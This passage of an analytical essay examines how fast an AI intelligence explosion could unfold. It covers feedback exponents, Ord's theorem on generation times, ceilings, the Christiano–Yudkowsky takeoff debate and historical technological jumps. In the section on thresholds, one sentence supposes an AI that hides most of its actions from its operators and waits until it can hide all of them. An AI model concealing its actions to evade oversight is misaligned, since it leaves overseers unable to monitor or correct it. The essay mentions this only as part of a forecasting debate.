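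GovAI and Cunningham and colleagues agree more than their tone suggests. GovAI also says automation hasn't yet produced large enough gains for an intelligence explosion, and adds that newer systems are probably approaching the threshold. It cites Cunningham and colleagues for this, so the agreement isn't independent confirmation. Eth and Davidson are also among the GovAI paper's co-authors. All of these papers draw on a small set of measurements, and better data on efficiency or the compute that experiments need could shift all their conclusions in the same direction.

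### Feedback after a one-off jump

An overhang can raise the growth rate once, whereas a feedback loop with p above 1 keeps raising it. Suppose λ and β are both 0.5, and a company suddenly gets enough idle chips to run a thousand times as many AI researchers. Growth immediately becomes about 32 times faster. If better software didn't increase the number of researchers, growth would then slow as ideas got harder to find, returning to its old pace once software was a thousand times more efficient.

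If better software does add researchers, p is 1 and growth stays 32 times faster. If β is 0.4 instead, p is 1.1, and each further tenfold improvement in software raises the growth rate by 26 percent, even with no idle chips left to use.

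## How the length of each improvement cycle and the ceiling shape growth

Equations like dA/dt = kA^p assume that AI improves continuously, so that each improvement, however small, immediately speeds up the next. In practice, AI improves in rounds, and an idea doesn't speed up later work until someone has tested it and trained a new model with it. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, published by the Oxford researcher Toby Ord in August 2026, works out what difference this makes. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time, a term physicists use for neutrons in a nuclear reactor.

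A round of AI improvement can take months or years, while the rounds in some other feedback loops are too short to matter. If a microphone stands 30 metres from its loudspeaker, for example, sound takes about a tenth of a second to reach it, so the volume rises in steps about a tenth of a second apart, which listeners may not notice.

### Why infinite growth needs ever shorter rounds

Suppose the growth exponent p is 2 and A starts at 1. If improvement is continuous, with dA/dt = A² per year, A becomes infinite after one year. If AI instead improves once a year, adding the current value of A² each time, A is 2 after one year, then 6, 42, 1,806 and 3.3 million in the following years, and about ten trillion after six years. This is far faster than exponential growth, but A is never infinite, because only a finite number of rounds happen before any given date and each adds a finite amount. The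 same is true if the rounds get shorter but never fall below some minimum length.

The doubling time would be misleading here because it shrinks toward zero even though every round still takes a year. In the fifth year A doubles almost 11 times, or about once every five weeks, and in the sixth it doubles about once every 17 days.

Ord states the exact condition as a theorem. Let Tₙ be the length of the nth round and ΔAₙ the amount it adds to A. Then A has a vertical asymptote exactly when

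ΣTₙ is finite and ΣΔAₙ is infinite

A passes every finite level before a certain date if and only if the lengths of all the rounds add up to a finite time and the improvements add up to an infinite total. If the total time is infinite, only finitely many rounds finish before any given date. If the total improvement is finite, A stays below some fixed level.

The first condition requires the rounds to get shorter quickly. Suppose the first round takes two years and the nth takes 1/n as long as the first. Ten rounds then take 5.9 years, a thousand take 15, and the total has no limit. If the nth round instead takes 1/n² as long, infinitely many rounds take only 3.3 years. The second condition is much easier to meet, since A can grow without limit even if each round adds less than the one before.

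Ord shows how sharp the first condition is by comparing two loops. In the first, the nth round takes 1/n as long as the first round, and each round multiplies A by 2^A. In the second, the nth round takes 1/n^1.01 as long as the first and adds only 1/n to A, yet only this loop has an asymptote.

The comparison also shows that we can infer little about speed from an asymptote. If A starts at 1 and the first round takes a month, both loops finish their fourth round after about two months. By then A has 620 digits in the first loop but is only 3.1 in the second. The second loop needs more than eight years to reach its asymptote. The first is therefore far more worrying for anyone who has to prepare for one of these loops.

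### Solomonoff's doublings, with and without a floor

The speed explosion that Chalmers describes meets both conditions of the theorem. Computer speed doubles in two years, then in one year, then in half a year and so on, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years. The scenario is a simplified version of a model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff.

The original model, from Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, also includes money. Let c be the size of the computer science community, counting both people and AI, x the computing power that a dollar buys, and R the rate of spending on AI researchers. Then

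dc/dt = Rx and d(ln x)/dt = ac

where the constant a makes x double every four years when c is 1, its starting value. If a year's spending at the starting price buys as much research capacity as the whole human community has, c becomes infinite after about 4.6 years. With a tenth of that spending it takes about 11 years, and with a hundredth about 21.5. Spending a hundred times less delays the asymptote less than fivefold, because computing keeps getting cheaper in the meantime.

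Solomonoff predicted growth of at least a hundredfold over the 11 years, rather than infinite growth. He wrote that infinities of this kind usually mean the equations have stopped being valid.

The equations set no minimum time for making a new generation of computers. Suppose no doubling in the simplified version can take less than a month. The first five doublings still take 46.5 months. The sixth would have taken about three weeks but now takes a month, as does every later one. After four years, when speed becomes infinite in the version without a minimum, computers are 64 times as fast as at the start. From then on their speed doubles every month, which is exponential growth, and a year later they are about 262,000 times as fast as at the start.

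So this floor removes the asymptote without making growth slow. A one-year floor would make it slow, since computers would be only eight times as fast after four years and would double in speed annually. Ord is very probably right that rounds can't shrink to zero, but the speed of takeoff depends more on how short they can get.

Once the cycle length reaches its floor, growth is exponential only if every round multiplies A by the same factor, which Ord finds quite plausible. If every round adds the same amount, A rises in a straight line. If the factor itself increases from round to round, growth remains faster than exponential.

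Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) analyse a case of this last kind in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*. In their model, improved AI joins the research workforce only after a fixed delay, while ideas get harder to find immediately. They prove that any delay, however short, removes the asymptote. If r, the returns to research, is 1.386 and efficiency initially grows at a rate equivalent to doubling every 4.5 months, efficiency reaches infinity in about 17 months without a delay. With a three-month delay it never does, but in the long run the logarithm of A doubles about every 6.4 months. Software that is a thousand times more efficient than at the start would then be a million times more efficient 6.4 months later, and a trillion times after another 6.4 months.

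Once rounds of improvement reach the floor on their length, whether growth becomes exponential therefore depends on r. If r is 1, each round brings the same percentage gain and growth is exponential, but if r is above 1, the percentage gain rises with each round and growth is faster than exponential.

### Which rounds take days and which take years

Forethought distinguishes three feedback loops, in which AI improves software, chip technology or the production of chips. The length of an improvement cycle varies enormously between and within these loops. The table adds two examples from Ord, the harness at the fast end and lithography at the slow end.

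| What AI improves | Length of a round | What takes the time |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and harnesses | Seconds to a day | Testing the change |
| A finished model | Days to months | Additional training |
| A new model | About 3 months | The full training run |
| Chip designs for existing factories | Many months | Making a stock of the new chips |
| Machines that make chips | Many months or longer | Building the machines, fitting them into factories and making the chips |
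| The number of chip factories | Years | Construction |
| The successor to today's most advanced lithography, which prints the patterns on chips | Decades | Research and engineering |

Longer rounds of improvement probably matter more than the shortest ones. Ord considers an AI that keeps redesigning its own harness. It might complete a round in seconds, but the improvements would soon run out because the model inside the harness stays the same. Better harnesses could produce a sudden gain, but sustained growth requires better models, and each round of model improvement currently includes about three months of training.

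When software becomes twice as efficient, a company would normally use the gain to train a more capable model, but it could instead train an equally capable one in half the time. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates how much spending some gains on shorter training would slow acceleration. Its very rough central guess is that software efficiency must double five times to make research twice as fast. One more doubling halves the training time, so the whole cycle runs twice as fast after six doublings instead of five. On this estimate, retraining slows the acceleration by only about 20 percent.

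If training time halves with every six doublings of efficiency, it never has to get implausibly short. Forethought estimates that software efficiency can improve by about 12 more orders of magnitude, or 40 doublings. After all 40, a three-month training run would take a little under a day. In an aggressive scenario, where the pace of research doubles with each doubling of efficiency, training time halves with every two doublings, and the same run would end up taking seven seconds. A minimum training time would therefore hardly affect the central case, but it would rule out the most extreme one.

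The 20 percent figure assumes that companies shorten training gradually as research speeds up. Forethought also models a sudden start, in which AI takes over all the research while training still takes 100 days and software already improves about ten times faster than it did in 2025. With typical inputs, the model reaches infinity after 16 months, compared with 5 months if no retraining is necessary. So retraining delays an intelligence explosion most when automation arrives suddenly. Even if automation came as a complete surprise, there would probably be at least ten months before the model's endpoint, unless improvements to already trained AI systems were very large. The exact timings deserve little weight, because Forethought calls the paper a rough research note and this model, too, lets training become arbitrarily short.

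The rounds that involve hardware are much harder to shorten. Forethought expects companies to automate the loops with short rounds first, then use the better AI to shorten the others, for example by finding faster ways to build factories. It thinks the theoretical minimum length of a round is very short. Fruit flies have brains and can double their numbers in days, although Forethought concedes that a fly's brain can't run many kinds of software as a chip can. If chip production could double as quickly, and some software improvements take only a day, effective compute could conceivably double about once a day, or 100 times as fast as it did when the paper came out. But that is a guess at what physics allows, and a new factory still takes years to build.

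### Ceilings

However short the rounds become, growth stops when there is nothing left to improve. People often assume that an intelligence explosion would continue until AI was as intelligent as anything can be. Ord lists several places where it could stop, most of them earlier:

- Intelligence itself has limits. Even a perfect reasoner has to run experiments to learn some facts, can lose an unfair game, and can't predict a chaotic system far ahead.
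- Resources are limited. The solar system has one star, and expansion beyond it would be slow.
- A type of hardware has a best version. The best possible silicon chip may be far worse than physics allows.
- A type of algorithm has a best version too, and the best possible neural network may be far from the best use of the same compute.
- Training data may lack information that some skills need, especially knowledge that people can't put into words.
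- The starting AI may have flaws that bring improvement to a halt before any of these limits.

Some of these ceilings are permanent, and others last only until someone invents a replacement. The limits of silicon, for example, apply only until chips are made of something else. But replacing silicon would take one of the slow rounds, so a fast software loop could reach its ceiling within months and then stall for years until new hardware is available. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* calls a scenario like this "bumpy". Software improves rapidly by about 3 orders of magnitude and then slows, and progress later picks up again through chips and factories. In the paper's "rapid" scenario, software improves by 6 orders of magnitude or more, and the resulting AI shortens the hardware rounds so much that progress never noticeably slows.

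The data ceiling is also open to dispute. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* accepts that no human data exists above human level, so AI would have to produce it. The paper argues that this would slow an explosion but not stop it, because reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts, can already produce such data. That is convincing for chess, where the result of a game shows which moves worked, but less so for skills that nobody knows how to score.

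A ceiling can be almost invisible from below. Ord models it by subtracting a damping term from the growth equation:

dA/dt = f(A) − f(A)²/K

where f(A) is the growth there would be without a ceiling, and K sets the ceiling's height. If f(A) = A² and K is a million, A can't rise above 1,000. When A is 100, the damping term reduces growth by only 1 percent, and even at 500 the reduction is 25 percent. Without a ceiling, a curve that starts at A = 1 would become infinite at time 1. With one, it stays close to the original curve until shortly before that time, climbs most of the way in the last hundredth, and levels off.

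In 1960, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted a curve to two thousand years of world population. As Li and colleagues recall, the curve reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. Population growth began to slow within the decade. The formula described the past well but contained no information about what would end the growth.

### Four phases

Putting a floor under generation time and a ceiling over capability gives Ord a picture of an intelligence explosion in four phases:

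1. Human researchers do the work, and AI improves exponentially at roughly the pace they can sustain.
2. AI takes over more and more of the research. Rounds get shorter, so growth is faster than exponential.
3. Rounds reach their minimum length. Growth is exponential again, but at machine speed.
4. AI approaches a ceiling, and growth levels off.

Suppose that in phase 1 capability doubles every six months. In phase 2, each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before, until doublings take one month. That happens after 17 doublings, or 50 months, when AI is about 130,000 times as capable as at the start of phase 2. If the ceiling is a trillion times that starting level, or 40 doublings, the remaining 23 doublings occur in phase 3 and take 23 months. Reaching the ceiling from the start of phase 2 takes about six years, not counting any slowdown near the ceiling.

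We can now change one assumption at a time:

| Change | Total improvement | Time to the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| None | Trillionfold | 6.1 years |
| The ceiling is lower | Millionfold | 4.4 years |
| Rounds never get shorter | Trillionfold | 20 years |
| The floor is one week | Trillionfold | 5 years |
| Every round takes ten times as long | Trillionfold | 61 years |

The ceiling determines how far growth can go. Lowering it ends growth sooner but doesn't change the curve below it. The strength of the feedback determines the curve's shape. Growth without feedback is exponential and takes 20 years, and feedback makes it faster than exponential. The length of each improvement cycle determines how quickly growth happens in calendar time. If every cycle takes ten times as long, the curve keeps its shape, but the first doubling takes five years, which is too slow to call a fast takeoff.

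Lowering the floor from a month to a week saves only about a year in this example, because most of the six years pass before the rounds get that short. When each round is only slightly shorter than the last, the early rounds take most of the time. A company that already trains its models in a month when AI takes over the research would therefore gain much more than a company that starts with longer training runs but might eventually cut them to a day.

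Ord's four phases occur only if rounds reach the floor on their length before AI reaches the ceiling. If the ceiling in this example were only a thousandfold improvement, AI would reach it after ten doublings, when a round still took more than two months, and there would be no phase 3. Phase 3 also disappears if r stays above 1, because growth then keeps accelerating after rounds stop getting shorter, as in Li and colleagues' model.

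Ord doubts that self-improvement will set off an intelligence explosion. In the summary of his July 2026 interview with Robert Wiblin, his answer is "probably" not, with emphasis on the "probably". But he warns that AI research could become dangerously fast without one. If AI made every step of research ten times faster and the speed-up never increased, the curve of progress would keep the same shape as with human researchers alone, with no asymptote and no additional acceleration. There would still be a decade of progress every year, so a law that took two years to pass would take effect after twenty years' worth of change.

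## The case for gradual progress

Most people who expect gradual progress in AI don't expect it to be slow. Christiano, probably the best known of them, thinks the transition to very powerful AI will take only a few years. He disagrees with his opponents about what the world will look like when that AI arrives. They expect life to go on much as it did in 2018 until one group gains an overwhelming advantage. Christiano thinks weaker AI will already have transformed the economy before very powerful AI arrives, so governments and companies will have had some practice dealing with AI.

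He sometimes puts this as a paradox: a slower takeoff means faster progress, because AI has large effects sooner. Yudkowsky objects that this holds only if both sides agree on the date of superintelligence. People who expect a gradual takeoff usually also expect it to finish later.

### The slightly worse AI

Christiano argues that before anyone builds an extremely capable AI, someone will build a slightly worse one that has nearly as large an effect. The earlier objection that slightly worse AI would already have filled any idle hardware uses the same reasoning, but Christiano applies it to every proposed cause of a jump. An AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before one that is excellent at it, and an AI that takes companies months to deploy will come before one they can deploy in a day. If general ability is very useful, developers will accept a slow or expensive system to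 get it early, so the first general AI will be clumsy.

Competition for profit gives developers a reason to build weaker AI first. Christiano argues that if someone can raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world, then it was almost certainly worth raising half as much six months earlier to train a weaker one that could still transform the world.

Suppose a $10 billion training run produces an AI that earns $1 trillion a year. If a $5 billion run six months earlier produces an AI that is a tenth as useful, that AI earns $50 billion before the better one arrives, so somebody will surely build it. If it is only a thousandth as useful, it earns $500 million and loses most of its investors' money. Competition ensures that developers build these intermediate AIs when they are profitable, so the argument for gradual progress depends on how steeply usefulness rises with spending.

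Yudkowsky thinks a technology's effect often rises very steeply. He grants that a breakthrough has precursors with most of its technology, but not that they have most of its effect. The Wright brothers built prototypes before the Flyer, but none was a slightly slower powered aeroplane. A year before Bitcoin, no cryptocurrency with 95 percent of its ideas handled a tenth as many transactions. DeepMind's AlphaGo added little to existing AI techniques, yet it broke the trend in how well computers played Go.

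Something outside the machine can also set the threshold. An AI that can hide only 95 percent of its actions from its operators has a reason to wait until it can hide all of them. Sometimes a better technology changes almost nothing because something else is the obstacle. Yudkowsky says developers can already design a vaccine in a day, so an AI that does it in an hour would barely shorten the wait for an approved vaccine. He expects similar barriers throughout the economy until some AI is powerful enough to bypass them.

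These examples show that Christiano's second premise isn't a general law, but some of them are weak evidence about AI. Bitcoin succeeded in a market where the leader takes nearly everything, so a rival's small share is a poor measure of the quality of its technology. AlphaGo is a better example, because playing strength directly measures what the program could do.

The premise about self-improvement also doesn't specify how long "before" is. Yudkowsky objects that it suggests five years, though five days would also satisfy it. As in Fermi's pile, a small change in the multiplication factor can determine whether a process levels off or keeps growing.

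Gradualists can argue that AI's contribution to AI research has to equal the human contribution before it can exceed it. When the two are equal, research runs at only about twice its old pace. If AI could contribute far more than people, it would have overtaken them earlier. This is right as long as AI's contribution grows continuously, but continuous growth can be fast. If the contribution starts at 1 percent of the human one and doubles every month, it catches up in under seven months and is a hundred times as large less than seven months after that.

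### Chimpanzees and humans

Christiano considers the difference between chimpanzees and humans the best argument for a fast takeoff. A chimpanzee's brain is about a third the size of a human's, but chimpanzees have far less than a third of human technology. If tripling the brain and adjusting its design a little made that much difference, a modest improvement to an AI might too.

He still finds the comparison weak, because evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for science or technology. Those abilities were a side effect of whatever helped apes to reproduce, and a side effect can change abruptly while the selected traits change smoothly. But AI developers select for usefulness, so they would make the AI equivalent of a chimpanzee as useful as they could, and the resulting system would be very different from a chimpanzee.

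A harder version of the comparison is between the mathematician John von Neumann and the average person, who was vastly worse at technical work but had a brain of roughly the same size. Christiano concedes that his reply is somewhat weaker here, since evolution came closer to selecting humans for technical ability.

Yudkowsky replies that Christiano has explained why evolution produced a leap but hasn't shown that AI development won't produce one. Natural selection can add only a few genes at a time, so the existence of humans shows that a small change to an ape's brain can make a huge range of skills possible at once. Brains that evolved for chipping handaxes and outwitting rivals could also build nuclear plants. AI developers could find a similar design, whatever they were selecting for.

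He acknowledges that current training methods take a different route. Models learn enormous numbers of shallow patterns, so they can be useful in many fields before they have the deeper generality of a human, or even of a chimpanzee. In 2021 he didn't expect such a model to have huge effects, but he couldn't rule it out.

Language models already do part of the research at the companies that build them, so they are much closer to Christiano's useful chimpanzee than to a real one. This supports his point about selection. It doesn't rule out a further leap from these models to something more general, and the human case is still the best reason to think one is possible.

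### Many small innovations

The economist Robin Hanson, who debated Yudkowsky about this in 2008, argues that progress comes mostly from a great many small innovations. Many firms make these innovations, which spread when firms sell them, leak them or copy them from one another. An AI that could do most human work would need more of them than any one firm could supply, so no firm would get far ahead of the rest of the economy.

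Growth is smoother when it comes from many small steps. If a field produces about 10,000 independent innovations of equal size in a typical year, the total usually varies by only about 1 percent. If it produces four, the total usually varies by about 50 percent. But if one innovation is worth as much as the other 9,999 together, the year in which it arrives will see about twice as much progress as the years around it.

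Switching to a different type of algorithm can make a computation thousands of times faster. Sorting a list by comparing every item with every other takes about n² steps for n items, while better methods take about n log n. The better methods are about 100 times faster for a thousand items and about 50,000 times faster for a million. Because the gain grows with the size of the problem, such a discovery matters most when people already have powerful computers. When someone suggested this to Christiano as a cause of fast takeoff, he replied that he knew of no such case with a significant economic impact, and that even one would make him more sympathetic to the idea.

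Yudkowsky expects a few general insights, combined in one system, to matter more than thousands of small ones spread across an industry. His examples are the transformer's effect on text prediction and AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. AlphaFold 2 supports both sides, because many of its ingredients already existed in the field, as Hanson would expect, but only DeepMind knew how to combine them, and the result shocked specialists.

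Hanson's argument also depends on how quickly ideas spread compared with how quickly the leader advances. If AI makes research ten times faster and rivals still need six months to copy each advance, a six-month lead is worth five years of progress at today's pace. Rivals could use AI to copy faster, but improvements that an AI makes to its own workings may be harder to transfer than a published design. One firm could therefore pull far ahead even if small innovations kept average progress smooth.

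### Harder ideas and growth limits

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad argues that growth would slow long before self-improving AI became orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. His first reason is that the singularity hypothesis is an ambitious claim that needs very strong evidence, and showing that such growth is physically possible isn't enough. His other four reasons concern growth itself, and recent estimates bear on some of them much more than others.

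One of Thorstad's premises is that ideas get harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond where the easy fish are caught first. After adjusting for inflation, each billion dollars of drug research in the United States led to more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s, but fewer than one by the 2000s. His closest example to AI is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. To sustain it from 1971 to 2014, the industry had to increase its research effort 18-fold.

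Estimates of r, the returns to research, already take this decline into account. Under Moore's law, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times over those 43 years while research effort doubled about four times, so r was about 5. If research effort had grown as fast as the number of transistors, progress would have accelerated despite the decline. Estimates of r for AI software are lower and fall on both sides of the threshold of 1. Thorstad may be right about AI, but the fact that ideas get harder to find isn't enough to show it.

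Thorstad's second premise is that a single bottleneck can slow the whole process. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of an algorithm's work without limit, but not the last tenth, the algorithm gets at most ten times faster. Whitfill and Wu tried to measure the most important bottleneck, compute for experiments, and got two opposite answers. If bottlenecks limited AI research to ten times its old pace, that would rule out the endless acceleration he is criticising, but not an intelligence explosion by GovAI's definition.

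Recent estimates are least informative about physical limits. Thorstad points out that the transistors in the best circuits are only about ten times as wide as an atom and that new chip plants cost billions of dollars. These are good reasons to expect hardware progress to slow, but they don't apply to software. Forethought estimates that software has about 12 orders of magnitude of improvement left, though this figure is mostly conjecture.

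Thorstad also argues that computing power has to grow exponentially to produce linear gains in performance. He cites Neil Thompson and colleagues, who found this pattern in chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil reservoir modelling. The Epoch Capabilities Index seems to follow it too, since Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each doubling of software efficiency adds about the same number of points.

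The pattern is real, but its meaning depends on the scale. The Elo ratings used in chess and Go are logarithmic, so every 400 extra points multiply a player's odds against a given opponent by ten. If a program gains 400 points every decade, its rating rises linearly while its odds of beating that opponent grow exponentially. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each point on Epoch's index adds about 9 percent to research effort. These increases also compound, so linear gains on a test can accompany exponential gains in research.

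### How often technologies jump

Yudkowsky and Christiano both appeal to history, and each can find examples that support his view. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), last substantially updated in 2020, tries to count the sudden jumps in technological progress. It extends the earlier trend for each technology and measures how many years early a new record arrived. Suppose a measure has been rising by two units a year and stands at 600. If it reaches 800 five years later, it has made 100 years of progress in five, so the jump counts as 95 years.

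AI Impacts calls a jump large if it is worth at least a hundred years, and robust if it clearly departs from the earlier trend. Of the 38 trends in the survey, 20 had some jump of ten years or more, and 12 had at least one that was both large and robust. Ten events produced all the large, robust jumps:

- the Pyramid of Djoser, in the height of structures
- the steamship *Great Eastern*, in the size of ships
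- the first and second transatlantic telegraph cables, in the speed of short messages
- the Paris Gun of the First World War, in the altitude that a human-made object reached
- the first non-stop transatlantic flight, in the speed of crossing the ocean
- the George Washington Bridge, in the length of bridge spans
- nuclear weapons, in the power of explosives for their weight
- the first intercontinental missiles, in the speed of delivering a weapon across the Atlantic
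- the superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇, in the temperature at which a material can conduct without resistance

The figure of 12 out of 38, or 32 percent, overstates how common such jumps are, because the researchers were looking for trends likely to contain them. AI Impacts (2019) says they followed no formal procedure for choosing cases. *A prior for technological discontinuities*, a separate count on LessWrong, found "big" discontinuities in 12 of 50 technologies. It assumed that about a third of those 12, or 8 percent of the 50, would pass AI Impacts' stricter test.

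The speed record for crossing the Atlantic shows how gradual progress can produce a jump. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, notes that the Wright brothers' plane of 1903 was about as fast as the record-holding ocean liners of 1909. If it could have crossed the Atlantic, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend. Planes became much faster over the next sixteen years, but this didn't affect the record until one had the range to cross non-stop. That plane averaged about four times the speed of the fastest liner.

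Missiles produced a similar jump. An unpowered missile has to travel extremely fast to cross an ocean, so the first one to do it was bound to be far faster than any plane. This supports Yudkowsky's view that smooth technical progress can have sudden effects. But anyone who had followed the speed and range of rockets could have seen the jump coming, which is the kind of warning gradualists expect.

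Other patterns support the gradualists. AI Impacts found that trends in product features, such as the size of ships, had an average of 4.6 jumps each, counting both large and small ones. The six trends that came closer to measuring what a product was for had only two jumps in total, neither of them large. This fits Christiano's claim that progress is smoother in whatever people are trying to improve, though six trends is a small sample.

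The *Great Eastern* was a jump in ship size that nobody much needed. It weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, but its owners never filled its holds and ran it at a loss. According to Grace, it was about 400 years ahead of an exponential or linear trend, but only 11 to 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic one, which fitted the growth of warships better. That hyperbola reached infinite ship size in the late 1860s. Whether a point counts as a jump can therefore depend on the curve fitted to the earlier points, and a huge increase can look ordinary if growth was already accelerating.

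Jumps also tended to come with lasting changes in the rate of progress. Grace counted 15 trends whose growth rate changed sharply, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. She describes this as a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a sudden advance in AI would be a reason to expect progress to stay fast afterward.

Only two of the trends were about AI. Chess programs improved so smoothly that a point four years ahead of the trend was unusual. AlexNet, the neural network whose success in a 2012 image-recognition contest did much to start the current era of AI, was only a few years ahead of previous results. Two trends can't show that AI never jumps, and neither involved AI that improved AI. The survey justifies starting with a fairly low probability of a large jump on any particular measure, but it provides much less evidence about growth that is smooth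 and very fast.

### The search for earlier overhangs

AI Impacts also looked for overhangs in other technologies, meaning cases in which something outside a technology halted its progress, the inputs to it kept improving, and it then quickly returned to its old trend. It searched several hundred graphs and found no clear example.

The closest case was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939 because of the Second World War and didn't properly resume until 1963. By then engineers had developed jet engines for aircraft. A jet-powered car broke the record that year, and the record rose very quickly for two years, but it stalled again just short of the old trend.

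AI Impacts suggests several reasons why such cases are rare. Governments seldom lift a restriction completely. While the restriction is in force, investors and skilled workers go elsewhere, and suppliers have less reason to improve the inputs.

One proposed counterexample is the US Navy. Naval treaties restricted warship building in the 1920s and 1930s while aircraft kept improving. After the treaties lapsed and the United States entered the Second World War, it built an enormous fleet centred on aircraft carriers. By one set of figures, the navy's total tonnage grew almost sixfold between 1940 and 1945.

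The sudden growth of the US fleet is weak evidence for an overhang. The figures mix warships with auxiliary ships, and some seem to be wrong by a factor of ten. Most other great powers show no similar pattern. The United States would have built many ships during a war with Japan even if no treaty had limited it earlier. Better aircraft made carriers more valuable, but wartime spending explains most of the growth.

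A more serious objection is that most of these technologies were limited by research on their own designs, so cheaper or better inputs didn't help them much. If compute limits AI, better chips could accumulate during a pause and produce rapid growth afterwards. The closest match, the land speed record, fits this objection because the missing input was a more powerful engine.

AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* compares two simple models of what would happen after a pause in large training runs. In the first, developers catch up with where they would have been without the pause. In the second, they continue at the old rate from where they stopped. If the compute available for training grows fourfold a year and the pause lasts three years, developers in the first model immediately train with 64 times as much compute as before the pause, while those in the second take three years to reach that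 level.

AI Impacts expects the truth to lie between the two. Developers learn from each training run how to do the next, larger one. They would also have missed the revenue and research tools that better models would have provided in the meantime. But some of the 64-fold increase would be available at once, and nobody knows how much of it developers could use well.

The search was meant to inform policy, so it also excluded pauses caused by technical difficulties. Those pauses may be more relevant to takeoff. Progress in optical cables, for example, stalled because the next generation needed three changes at once. After engineers made all three, performance rose quickly back to the old trend. This resembles the missing insight that defenders of overhangs have in mind, though on a much smaller scale.

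### Smooth inputs and a short takeoff

Davidson's model for Open Philanthropy takes a middle position on takeoff speed. It assumes that AI's abilities depend on effective compute, which is the amount of physical computing multiplied by the efficiency of the software, and that neither factor jumps suddenly. *Davidson on takeoff speeds*, a summary on the blog Astral Codex Ten, explains that early systems such as the coding model Codex speed up AI research a little, later ones speed it up more, and nearly human-level ones do most of it. The early stages therefore take slightly less time than a simple extrapolation would predict, and the last ones take much less.

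Suppose AI needs 10,000 times as much effective compute to do all cognitive tasks as to do 20 percent of them. If effective compute grows tenfold every year, going from 20 percent to all of them takes four years. If the first tenfold increase takes a year but each later one takes half as long as the one before, because AI does more of the research, it takes just under two years. Effective compute grows without a sudden jump in both cases, but governments have about half as much time to respond in the second.

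Davidson's median estimate of three years for going from 20 percent to 100 percent dates from 2023. His later paper with Eth and the GovAI paper they both co-wrote use newer estimates of how quickly software improves. But both papers start later, when AI can already do all AI research, so they don't update that median.

The main weakness of Davidson's model is its assumption that ability rises smoothly with effective compute. *Davidson on takeoff speeds* contrasts this assumption with a world in which one key insight takes AI from far below human level to human level or beyond. The model can produce a short takeoff, but it can't rule out such an insight.

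### Where the two sides agree

Yudkowsky and Christiano disagree less than their arguments make it seem. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three. *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, which critiques his reply to the chimpanzee argument, points out that even the continuous takeoff he expects is much faster than any mainstream forecast. It suggests comparing both men's views with the mainstream instead of with each other.

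Yudkowsky accepts that powerful AI will have precursors, and that a company might earn a lot of money from one, such as a superhuman translator, for six months or so. He doesn't think this would change the outcome. Christiano doesn't think a gradual takeoff would be safe either. He has warned that a few years of very rapid change could easily be too little time for people who hadn't prepared.

Christiano and Yudkowsky still disagree about the order of events. Christiano expects AI to transform the economy before it becomes powerful enough to take over the world. Yudkowsky expects regulation and slow adoption to limit AI's economic effects until some system is powerful enough to get around those obstacles.

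## Which observations would tell the accounts apart, and what they show so far

A released overhang, a feedback loop and gradual progress would each leave a different mark on measurements of AI:

| Account | Growth over time | If human effort and compute stop growing | After a pause in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released overhang | One rapid rise, which flattens once developers have used up the gap | Growth continues until the gap is gone | Unusually fast growth until AI is back on the old trend |
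| Feedback with p above 1 | The growth rate keeps rising | The growth rate still keeps rising | Growth resumes at the rate it had reached |
| Gradual progress | A steady growth rate that tracks inputs | Growth slows as ideas get harder to find | Growth resumes at roughly the old rate |

The clearest test would be to hold human effort and compute fixed, but the industry has added researchers and chips every year, so observers mostly have to judge from the shape of growth.

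A single increase from one steady rate to another isn't enough to tell the accounts apart, because a feedback loop with p above 1 has to keep raising the rate.

### Why the curves are easy to confuse

Growing spending can accelerate progress even if AI does none of the research, and the result can look like AI improving itself. Better AI earns more revenue, the revenue pays for more chips and researchers, and they produce better AI. To measure AI's own contribution to research, an observer has to know how fast the other inputs grew and subtract their effect.

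The growth rate of several companies' combined revenue can also rise when no company's own rate does, because the faster-growing companies become a larger share of the total. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, finds that the combined revenue of the frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in 2026. But OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, and Anthropic's share of the total was rising.

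Suppose one of two companies starts with 90 percent of sales and triples its sales every year, while the other starts with 10 percent and grows tenfold. Their total sales grow 3.7-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.9-fold in the third, although neither company's growth rate has changed. A chart of the best AI model from any company can bend upward in the same way when a company that improves faster takes the lead.

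Whether progress appears to accelerate can depend on the scale used to measure it. The same progress can be linear on one scale and exponential on another, as with the Elo ratings of chess programs, and *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* suggests that there may be no fact about which scale is right.

Whether growth is faster than exponential therefore depends on the scale, but changing the scale usually doesn't affect whether the curve has a vertical asymptote, because if a quantity passes every finite level before some date, so does its logarithm. This is useful only to someone who can see the whole curve.

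Suppose a measure of AI grows by 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next and 30 percent in the third. In the power-law model, this rise would mean that p is above 1 and an asymptote is coming. Ord points out that if the monthly rate keeps rising by 10 percentage points each month, the measure grows roughly as e^(0.05t²), with t in months. This curve rises more than a thousandfold in the first year but has no asymptote.

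No finite set of measurements can confirm or rule out an explosion without an assumption about the rest of the curve. Growth can be slow over one range of capability and much faster over the next, or the reverse. Ord still counts increasing returns over the measured range as some evidence for an explosion, and suggests also looking at how those returns are changing and how far generation times could fall. Near the threshold, small differences matter a great deal, and the available measurements are rough.

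### The Epoch Capabilities Index

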